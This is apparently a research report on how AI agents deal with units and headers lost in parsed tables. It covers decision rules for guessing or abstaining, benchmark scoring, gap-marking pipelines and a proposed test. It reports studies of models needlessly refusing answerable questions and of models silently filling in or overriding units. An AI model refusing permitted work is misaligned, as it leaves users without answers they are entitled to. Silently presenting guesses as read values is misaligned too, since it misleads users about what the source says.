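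When units are missing not at random (MNAR), the available documents may not determine *p*. In the example from the section on missing-data theory, a parser that loses "millions" four times as often as "thousands" lowers the probability that a missing unit is "thousands" from 0.80 to 0.52. If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 10, the average penalty for guessing rises from 2 to 4.8, just below the penalty for checking. An agent that doesn't know how often the parser loses each unit can't tell which probability applies.

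### Choosing without a single probability

One alternative is minimax regret, which Dominitz and Manski trace to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1951. The regret of an action is how much worse its outcome is than the best action's would have been in the same circumstances. The decision maker chooses the action whose largest possible regret is smallest.

If the agent knows nothing about *p*, it can choose the option with the smaller maximum regret. If the guess is wrong, checking would have been best, so guessing has a regret of *L* − *c*. If the guess is right, checking has a regret of *c*. The agent therefore checks whenever the loss from checking, *c*, is less than half the loss from a mistake, *L*, even if the guess is almost certainly right. This rule is too cautious when there is good evidence for one unit.

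The method is more useful when the agent can put limits on *p*. Suppose it knows that *p* is between 0.52 and 0.80, a wrong answer costs 20, and checking costs 5:

| Action | Average cost if *p* = 0.80 | Average cost if *p* = 0.52 | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Infer | 4 | 9.6 | 4.6 |
| Check | 5 | 5 | 1 |

Minimax regret favours checking, but an agent that relied on the 0.80 alone would infer. If the loss from a wrong answer were only 10, the expected loss from inferring would be between 2 and 4.8, which is always less than the loss of 5 from checking. The agent could then infer without settling on a probability.

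Dominitz and Manski put more weight on starting with a realistic set of possibilities than on the choice between minimax regret and maximising expected benefit. They don't consider minimax regret the more intelligent rule. A set that is too small reflects what Manski calls "incredible certitude", a strong belief without a credible basis. They suggest the word "nihilist" for someone who ignores credible information. An agent would be ignoring credible information if it refused to rule out revenue of 6,085 euros for a company with 40,000 employees.

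The agent can also give an answer for each plausible unit. In document recognition, Ha (1997) describes rules that reject only the least likely classes. Keeping more classes lowers the risk of excluding the right one but makes the result less specific. For the revenue table, the agent could answer, "6.085 million euros if the table is in thousands, or 6.085 billion if it is in millions." These two units have a combined probability of 0.98.

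This works best when both candidate units lead to the same decision. If a lender requires revenue of at least 2 million euros, the company qualifies either way. If the lender requires 50 million, the outcome depends on the unit, so somebody has to check it.

### Should agents guess freely or refuse?

People routinely infer missing context. A driver who sees "60" on a road sign knows the unit from the country. An assistant who asked about every such gap would be little help. Strict abstention can also cost more than the errors it prevents. If a guess is right 99 percent of the time and a mistake costs $100, guessing costs $1 on average, while a check costs $5.

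There is some evidence of needless refusals. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), an instruction to abstain stopped GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from answering without evidence, but both also declined 10 percent of the answerable questions. The test had only 50 questions and the models got nearly all right, so the 10 percent was probably one or two refusals.

*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) found that models refused some questions even when a wrong answer carried no penalty and a right one earned a point. Yet when answering could only lose points, they refused just 6 to 42 percent of the time. Making such models more cautious in all cases would reduce bad guesses but increase needless refusals.

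The case for strict abstention is strongest where mistakes are dangerous or where someone has to prove what a document says. In medicine, a blood glucose reading of 20 is dangerously high in millimoles per litre and dangerously low in milligrams per decilitre, and the treatments are opposite. In law, language models have made up court cases, as Horokh and Rizzo mention. In an audit, even a correct guess is a problem, and a more accurate model wouldn't solve it, because the auditor needs evidence that the company reported in thousands and the agent's guess isn't evidence.

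Data journalists already work much like this. For *Dirty Data in the Newsroom*, Kasica, Berret and Munzner (2023) interviewed 36 of them from 31 news organisations about how they prepare data. Only one reported imputing missing values, and those covered six days of a year. The researchers attribute this reluctance to a professional norm of working only with material that might be publishable, and to legal worries about placeholder data getting into print.

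The journalists were also wary of other people's estimates. One dropped a story about rural internet access because the official data gave hypothetical rather than actual coverage. Another, unsure whether a dataset was complete, qualified specific claims with words such as "at least". This disclosure let the journalist publish without filling the gap.

However, caution can also lead people to abandon work or discard potentially useful data. Fifteen of the 36 journalists interviewed had abandoned projects because of problems such as messy, complex or unreliable data, and many spent a long time working out what their data meant. The interviews covered data preparation as a whole rather than lost headers specifically, but one journalist described receiving data with unexplained column names such as "ODCNLYTT". Kasica and colleagues also cite research in which AI practitioners in high-stakes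 fields discarded potentially valuable data because its metadata was missing.

The comparison with everyday inference is weaker for an agent that can open the original file. People often guess because checking is a nuisance, but for such an agent it may take almost no effort. If a mistake is 100 times as bad as having to check, the agent should guess only when it is more than 99% confident. It then has little reason to guess or abstain, so the dispute between free inference and strict abstention matters mostly when the original is unavailable.

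### How scoring rewards guessing

The tests that developers use to compare models may favour a guess even when checking or abstaining would be better for the user. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit. If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a guess with any chance of being right earns more on average than abstaining. An agent that always guessed "thousands" with 80 percent accuracy would score 80 percent on such a test, while one that admitted the unit was missing would score zero.

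Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*). An answer with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*) on average, so guessing beats abstaining only when *p* > *t*. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9.

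This is Chow's rule in a different form. Abstaining gives up the point for a right answer, so *c* is 1. A wrong answer gives up that point and also incurs the penalty, so *L* is 1 + *t*/(1 − *t*), or 1/(1 − *t*). The threshold 1 − *c*/*L* therefore equals *t*. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests systems that answer from retrieved documents, deducts 4 points for a wrong answer. That makes the threshold 0.8, so an agent that is 80 percent sure of the unit scores the same on average whether it guesses or abstains.

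The proposal still scores answers only as right, wrong or "I don't know", so a wrong guess with a clear warning loses as many points as one without a warning. Kalai and colleagues call this three-way split a "false trichotomy" and acknowledge that models can also express uncertainty by hedging or asking questions. A benchmark for lost headers and units would need to score those responses separately.

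*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the proposal more fundamentally, arguing that language models have no mechanism for detecting that an answer lacks support, so rewarding abstention can't teach them when to abstain. This goes too far, because in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the confidence of Google's Gemma 3 27B predicted both its errors and its abstentions, although the model gave its confidence too little weight against the threshold it was told to use. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that training with moderate rewards for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

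Stating the rule in the prompt has worked less well. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of small open models. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised average abstention from 20 to 91 percent at a threshold of 0.75. But with that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point.

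Larger models do somewhat better. Moon reports that in a later study by Kalai and colleagues, four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored worse than a model that never answered. Wang and colleagues found that models' behavior barely changed when the stated penalty for a wrong answer rose from 0.1 to 100 points.

Developers can instead ask the model for its confidence and have ordinary software apply the threshold. When Wang and colleagues did this with Humanity's Last Exam, all ten models scored better under high penalties. GPT-5 nano improved the most, from −0.688 to −0.004 on a scale where never answering scores 0. But all ten scores were still negative, because the models' confidence was inflated and the software couldn't correct for that.

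Moon's results suggest that developers should also calibrate the confidence scores on the kind of material the agent will handle. Scores calibrated on one set of trivia questions worked poorly on another at a threshold of 0.75. For lost units, developers should therefore calibrate on documents whose units the parser actually dropped, taking the correct units from the original pages.

### What to do in particular cases

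The table below applies these rules to some common cases. The recommendations are judgements, and they assume that the agent has noticed the gap.

| Case | Can the remaining evidence settle it? | Stakes | Page available? | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage growth from a table without a unit | The unit isn't needed | Any | Either | Give the percentage |
| Order of the years, with a growth column still present | Yes | Any | Either | Infer the order and explain how |
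| Revenue of a company whose size makes only one unit plausible | Almost | Low | No | Infer the unit and say so |
| Revenue of an unfamiliar company, for a rough summary | Partly | Low | No | Infer the unit and say so |
| Revenue of an unfamiliar company, for a loan decision | Partly | High | Yes | Check the page |
| The same loan decision | Partly | High | No | Give an answer for each unit and ask the user |
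| A hundred tables from one template, all without units | Partly | Low for each, high together | Yes | Check one page, and a few more if the template may vary |
| A blood glucose reading without a unit | Partly | High | No | Abstain and ask for the unit |
| Budgeted and actual figures without headers | No | Low | Yes | Check the page |
| A figure whose defining footnote is missing | No | Low | No | Give the figure and say that its definition is missing |

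## How can a pipeline keep gaps visible, and how can this be tested?

An agent can report a missing unit only if something in its input shows that the unit is missing. Parsing often removes that evidence along with the unit, so developers have to preserve it from the first step of the pipeline.

### Marking what the parser lost

Scholars who transcribe manuscripts have long had a way to mark missing text. The Text Encoding Initiative (TEI) maintains a set of tags for scholarly editions, including a "gap" tag that transcribers put wherever text is missing from the transcription. They can also record the reason, such as illegible ink, and the size of the gap, according to a guide to the tags from Queen Mary University of London (2017).

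A parser could do the same. If it can't read the caption of the invented revenue table, it could write "[gap: one line above the table, unreadable]".

Parsers can mark only the losses they detect. The open-source converter all2md logs "degraded events", such as a failed text recognition step, when it detects that it has lost or approximated content. A layout detector that overlooks a caption cannot log the loss. Confidence scores have a similar limit. LandingAI's parser scores the text and table cells in its output, so a caption missing from the output has no score. *Confidence Scores*, in the documentation for the parser Docling, describes grades for layout and text recognition, but in 2025 it still listed the score for tables as "not yet implemented".

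Catching unnoticed losses requires a comparison with the source. *O-Funnel* (Mustafa, 2026) describes software that converts XML, JSON and CSV files into a common structure, parses each file a second time, and stops if the two results differ in content. A scan has no exact text to compare against. Software could still look for print outside the boxes drawn by the layout detector, which would catch a missed caption but not a misread one.

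### Attaching units and headers to every cell

A unit that survives parsing can still be lost when software splits the text into passages. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) measures this risk in a long Indian financial document that gives most amounts in lakhs and some in crores, which are 100 times larger. A figure is typically 13 lines below the line that states its unit, and at most 143 lines below it. If a passage starts after the unit line but before the figure, it contains a plausible number with no unit.

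Copying the labels to every cell before the split prevents this. The total in the revenue table would become "Revenue, Total, 2025, thousands of euros: 6,085", which keeps its meaning in any passage.

*Semantic Triplet Restoration* (Zhao, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar format, in which each cell carries its row label and its full path of headers. On questions about Chinese tables, it scored about the same as HTML (86.2 versus 86.1). On numerical questions in another benchmark, it scored 60.7, while the HTML baseline scored 31.5. However, HTML from the parser PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 scored 61.0 on the same questions, so the labels on each cell probably explain little of that gain. The format did worse than HTML on open-ended analysis. It has no separate place for a unit, and the paper did not test what happens when one is missing.

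Attached labels can also be wrong. If a parser shifts the header row by one column, every cell gets a wrong label, and splitting the table removes the surrounding cells that might have exposed the error. Companies make such mistakes even when they label the numbers themselves. In XBRL, a format for machine-readable accounts, each number has its own unit and date. XBRL US (2025) reports that SEC staff found a company that reported the value of shares held by outside investors as $78 million in its readable filing but $78 in its XBRL data. The SEC's *Scaling Errors in Public Float* (2019) describes another company that reported $800 million as $8 billion. *The Ten Most Common XBRL Errors for Form 10-Ks*, by the law firm Cooley, lists wrong units and wrong dates as separate errors.

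### Separate codes for blank, unreadable and not found

When a pipeline extracts named fields, a single null can hide three different situations. For the unit of the revenue table, they would be:

| Code | Meaning | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | The page has a place for the unit, but nobody filled it in | Look for the unit elsewhere in the document |
| Unreadable | The page has text there that the system can't read | Enlarge the image or ask a person |
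| Not found | The system searched the parsed text and found no unit | Open the page, because the parser may have lost it |

Without such codes, people may have to reread the sources. In *HUGO-CS* (2026), a language model extracted data on cold spray, a coating process, from scientific articles. When the model left out a field, the researchers couldn't tell whether the article lacked the information or the model had missed it. They initially flagged every article with this kind of error for manual relabelling.

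Mustafa's software gives a reason for each missing field, such as finding no candidate or finding several that fit equally well. Mustafa, who works for the company Intellusion, tested it on structured files rather than scans. In a scanned document, "no candidate" could mean that the page never had the information or that the parser dropped it.

The codes work only if the schema allows them and every later program preserves them. If the schema requires a unit, the model is more likely to invent one. The model must also choose the right code. If it mistakes faint print for an empty field, it will report "blank" without flagging any uncertainty.

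### Recording what the system read and what it inferred

An inferred value should stay labeled as inferred for as long as anyone uses it. *Comparability in the public olfactory record* (2026), which describes a collection of data on smells, warns that users who can't tell strong values from weak ones will treat them alike. The collection therefore records each derived value's level of verification, the name of the system that extracted it, a date, and, if the value came from text, the original sentence.

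Manuscript editing offers a precedent for keeping gaps visible. UNF DHI's *Doubts, Comments and Editorial Additions*, a guide for a digital humanities project, gives editors one tag for text that is hard to read and another for text they have supplied by deduction. Both tags can include a level of certainty.

For the revenue table, a record might look like this:

| Item | Value | Method | Evidence |
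|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 6,085 | Read | "Total" row, first column |
| Year | 2025 | Inferred | Other tables put the latest year first |
| Unit | Thousands of euros | Inferred | None in the document |

Any result that depends on an inferred item should inherit that item's label. The increase of 65,000 euros would inherit the labels for both the unit and the year, but the growth of 1.08 percent would inherit only the label for the year. If the agent later finds the unit on the page, it can update the record and see which results to recalculate.

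A link to the page alone doesn't show that the system read the value there. In Microsoft's Content Understanding service, developers can set a field to extract a value, classify the content or generate something new. Confidence scores and source locations are off unless developers turn them on. According to Microsoft's glossary, generated values can have source locations too, so the record needs to include the method that produced each value as well as the location.

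*BatteryLake* (2026), a system for collecting battery data, has a stricter rule. The extractor must quote a source passage that supports the value, or abstain. Software can easily check that the passage occurs in the source, but judging whether it supports the value is harder. *TASCopilot* (2026), which describes an assistant for neutron-scattering research, makes the same point about real quotations attached to the wrong field.

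*VERDICT* (2026) reports a check on 235 numbers that a system extracted from chemistry articles. The check found 216 of them word for word in the articles. Another 15 were also there, but the system had put them under the wrong field name. A search for the number alone would have passed all 231, including the 15 mislabelled ones.

### Why totals cannot reveal a lost unit or lost years

Developers often check extracted tables by adding up the rows. In the revenue table, 4,210 + 1,875 = 6,085 and 3,980 + 2,040 = 6,020, so both columns pass. If each printed number stands for *k* euros, the first sum becomes

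4,210*k* + 1,875*k* = 6,085*k*

which is true for every *k*. The check therefore passes whatever the unit, and reversing the years leaves both sums unchanged.

*TableVision* (2026), a paper on historical tables, proves the general rule for a column whose printed figures add up. If *e*ᵢ is the error in row *i* and *e*ₜ is the error in the total, the check passes exactly when

Σ *e*ᵢ = *e*ₜ

Mistaking thousands for millions makes every amount 1,000 times too large. Each row's error is then 999 times its true amount, and the total's error is 999 times the true total, so the condition holds.

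Totals are still useful for finding misplaced values. In an example from the July *ExtractBench*, a form lists 49,412 units of water from producing wells, 11,510 from other wells and 60,922 in total. The model Gemma4 26B left the field for other wells empty, entered 11,510 as the total and put 60,922 in the field for hydrocarbons. Adding up the fields would have exposed the error, while searching the page for each number would have missed it because all the numbers were there.

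Equations that link two periods can reveal the order of the years. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives several, including the rule that a balance equals the previous balance plus credits and adjustments, minus debits. Checking this rule would usually catch reversed years but not a wrong unit. The paper also warns that a failed check may reflect an inconsistency in the original document.

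To find a missing unit, a check needs an amount whose unit is known. *Document-Level Tabular Numerical Cross-Checking* (2025) compares mentions of the same figure across a document's tables. If another table gives total revenue as 6.085 million euros, the comparison identifies the missing unit. This doesn't work if every table has lost its unit, even though the mentions will agree. The method also requires a lot of computation, because a document with thousands of numbers can produce millions of pairs to compare.

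A checker can also silently fill in missing values itself. *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents* (2025) describes invoice software that calculates some missing values from sums and assumes defaults for others, usually 0, or 1 for quantities. If the software calculates a missing amount from a sum, the check on that sum can no longer fail.

### Matching values to the source

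Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, combine sums with a search of the original text. In their July paper, the confidence score for an extracted amount has four parts:

- 0.30 if the exact number is in the document;
- 0.40 if it is next to the expected label, such as "Total Due";
- 0.15 if it has a valid format;
- 0.15 if it is within a plausible range.

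In their example, an amount with two digits swapped scores 0.30 instead of 1, and the system sends the document to a person. But if an agent reports the invented company's revenue as 6,085 million euros when the table is in thousands, the answer still scores at least 0.85, because 6,085 is in the document, next to "Total", in a valid format. It scores 1 if the range allows a company of that size.

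The published evaluation is limited. Răduță and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on 2,700 language-model responses with known errors, not on parsed tables. They measured the AUC, which is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen good response above a randomly chosen bad one, where 0.5 is chance. The simplified method, which uses matching and arithmetic, scored 0.640. A language model acting as a judge scored about 0.84, and averaging the two methods' scores gave a slightly worse result than the judge alone. Răduță and colleagues work for FlowX.AI, whose system they describe, and they acknowledge that the insurance case in their paper uses invented figures.

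### Comparing two readings of the same document

ExtractConf, which Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, introduced in June, looks for signs that a model filled in a field because the form demanded it. It works in four steps:

1. One call to a language model asks for the value of each field. This call tends to invent values for fields that are absent or unclear.
2. A second call scans the whole document and lists the values it finds for the same fields. This call tends to miss fields that don't stand out.
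3. Software compares the two values and their positions on the page. It also measures how readable the text is and how much probability the model gave to its own words.
4. A classifier, trained on fields with known answers, turns 40 such signals into a confidence score. People review the fields with low scores.

If the first call returns a value and the second finds none, the score should fall. This could help an agent that needs the unit of the revenue table. The first call might guess "thousands of euros", while the second would list a unit only if it found one. The method would help less if the parser had invented a caption, because both calls would find it.

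Kumar tested ExtractConf with GPT-4o on 267 invoice fields, and the model got about 73 percent of them right. ExtractConf had an AUC of 0.928, compared with 0.705 for the model's own word probabilities and 0.744 for agreement among five repeated calls. Without retraining, ExtractConf had an AUC of 0.858 on 828 receipt fields.

The second call accounts for only part of this result, since the AUC was already 0.911 without it. Measures of how well text recognition software could read the page reached an AUC of 0.896 on their own. These measures are good at finding smudged values, but they can miss a lost unit because the remaining numbers may all still be legible.

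Kumar also reports 99.1 percent accuracy after people take over the least certain 20 percent of fields. That can't be right for this test. If 73.3 percent of all fields are correct, the other 80 percent could be at most 91.6 percent accurate (73.3/80), even with a perfect ranking. Elsewhere the paper gives 99.1 percent for the "top confidence band", which may be a smaller group. Kumar works for Perfios, a software company, and tested only one language model.

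### A judge that checks the answer

A later check can also catch a unit that the model ignored. *Towards Expert Financial QA via Self-Improving RAG* (Xiong, Ghezavat and Hirpara, August 2026) describes a question-answering system in which one component retrieves passages from company filings, another writes an answer, and a judge either accepts the answer or triggers another attempt with more passages and more careful instructions.

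In one anonymised example, a filing gave revenue with the note "in millions". The first answer repeated the number without the note, which made it a million times too small. The judge rejected it, and the second answer was right. But the unit was still in the retrieved text. If the parser had lost it, the judge would have had the same incomplete table as the model that wrote the answer.

The system got 86 percent of 150 questions right when the judge could compare answers with the correct ones, up from 53 percent without retries. In real use, the judge has no correct answers, and for that condition Xiong and colleagues report a figure of only 31 percent. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that the judge accepted 117 of the 150 first answers. The judge sent back the other 33, and the system corrected 12 of them. Since about 70 first answers were probably wrong, the judge must have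 missed more than half of the wrong ones.

Part of the judge's score comes from a program that requires every number in the answer to appear in the retrieved text. It doesn't convert units, so it can reject "$394.3 billion" when the filing has "$394,300 million". For the revenue table, it would probably accept the incorrect "6,085 euros" and reject the correct "6.085 million euros".

### Going back to the page image

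When a mark, a code or a failed check shows that something is missing, the agent can look at the page again. No other measure here can recover a unit printed nowhere else. To do this, the agent needs a link from the parsed table to its place on the page. TEI's *Representation of Primary Sources* provides such links for manuscripts by connecting each piece of text to part of an image.

The agent should open the whole page rather than the parser's cut-out of the table. If the layout detector drew its box below the caption, the cut-out will lack the caption too. In a document like the Indian one, where a unit can be 143 lines away, the agent may also need to check earlier pages.

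Reading a scan again with a different tool can greatly improve results. *When Harness Beats Scale, and When Reading Beats Both* (2026) reports a test on clean digital documents that were turned into poor scans. A question-answering system scored 0.825 with the originals and 0 with text extracted from the scans by Tesseract, an older program. It scored 0.756 when a vision-language model transcribed the scans instead.

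But the vision-language model did well partly because it restored standard prefixes in identifiers from context. It did worse on dirtier real scans, where context couldn't supply the missing characters. An agent that asks such a model to reread a smudged caption may therefore get another guess. The agent should ask for the exact words, allow "unreadable" as an answer, and avoid suggesting a likely unit.

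### A test with four versions of each table

None of the evaluations above measures whether a model silently fills in a lost unit. The test proposed here would do so by extending the deleted-unit experiment suggested in the section on whether models notice gaps. It would give a model four versions of each table. For the revenue table, the question would be, "What was total revenue in 2025, in euros?"

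| Version | Line above the table | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | "in thousands of euros" | Whether the model can do the task, and how often it reports a gap that isn't there |
| Unit deleted | None | Whether the model fills an unmarked gap silently |
| Unit deleted, with a mark | "[unit unreadable]" | Whether it still does so when the gap is visible |
| Unlikely unit | "in hundreds of euros" | Whether it uses the printed unit or assumes the usual one |

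Majmudar and Filatova's puzzles, each with one example deleted, are a precedent for the second version. The fourth version also has precedents. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) distinguishes filling a gap from overriding legible but improbable text. In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) altered characters in Greek and Arabic pages and found that all five vision-language models deviated more from the printed text than traditional software did.

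A response counts as flagged if it answers but tells the user that the unit is missing or assumed. Doubts that appear only in the model's reasoning don't count, and neither does a general warning that the answer may contain errors. Answers that give a figure for each possible unit do count as flagged. The main measures are:

- **silent imputation rate** = answers without a flag / tables with a deleted unit
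- **silent error rate** = wrong answers without a flag / tables with a deleted unit
- **false alarm rate** = intact tables where the model reports a missing unit / all intact tables

Suppose researchers test a model on 200 tables and get these invented results:

| Version | Answered without a flag | Answered with a flag | Declined |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Intact | 184 | 10 | 6 |
| Unit deleted | 120 | 40 | 40 |
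| Unit deleted, with a mark | 30 | 90 | 80 |

The model gives answers for 160 of the 200 tables with deleted units and flags 40 of those answers. The other 120 have no flag, so the silent imputation rate is 60 percent. If 90 of the 120 are right, 30 are wrong, and the silent error rate is 15 percent. With 200 tables, the 95 percent margins of error are about 7 points for the first rate and 5 points for the second.

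If all 16 flags and refusals on the intact tables concern a missing unit, the false alarm rate is 8 percent. This measure is necessary because a model could get a silent imputation rate of zero by adding the same warning to every answer. The number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one silent error depends on the consequences discussed in the previous section.

Marking the gap cuts the silent imputation rate from 60 to 15 percent. Many of the silent imputations therefore happened because the model didn't detect the gap or didn't treat it as important, and developers could prevent these by improving the parser's output. Preventing the remaining 15 percent would require a change to the model or its instructions.

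For the fourth version, researchers would count how often the model ignores the printed unit. If it does so for 50 of the 200 tables, for example by answering 6,085,000 euros instead of 608,500, the rate is 25 percent. Some of its right answers on the intact tables may then also come from assuming the usual unit rather than reading the printed one. Using the unlikely printed unit and commenting on it does not count as an error.

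The choice of tables can change the results. If three quarters of them were in thousands, a model that always guessed thousands would get 90 of 120 silent answers right, on average. Researchers should report the error rate for each unit separately. They should also use invented companies, so the model can't remember the figures, and remove any other clue to the unit from the document. A second set of tables, whose units a real parser lost, would show whether the results from random deletions also hold for real parsing errors.

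To test an agent instead of a single model call, researchers could make the original page available and record whether the agent opens it. If the agent takes the unit from the page, it has recovered the unit rather than imputed it. The same four versions would work for lost year labels, with columns in an unusual order instead of the unlikely unit.
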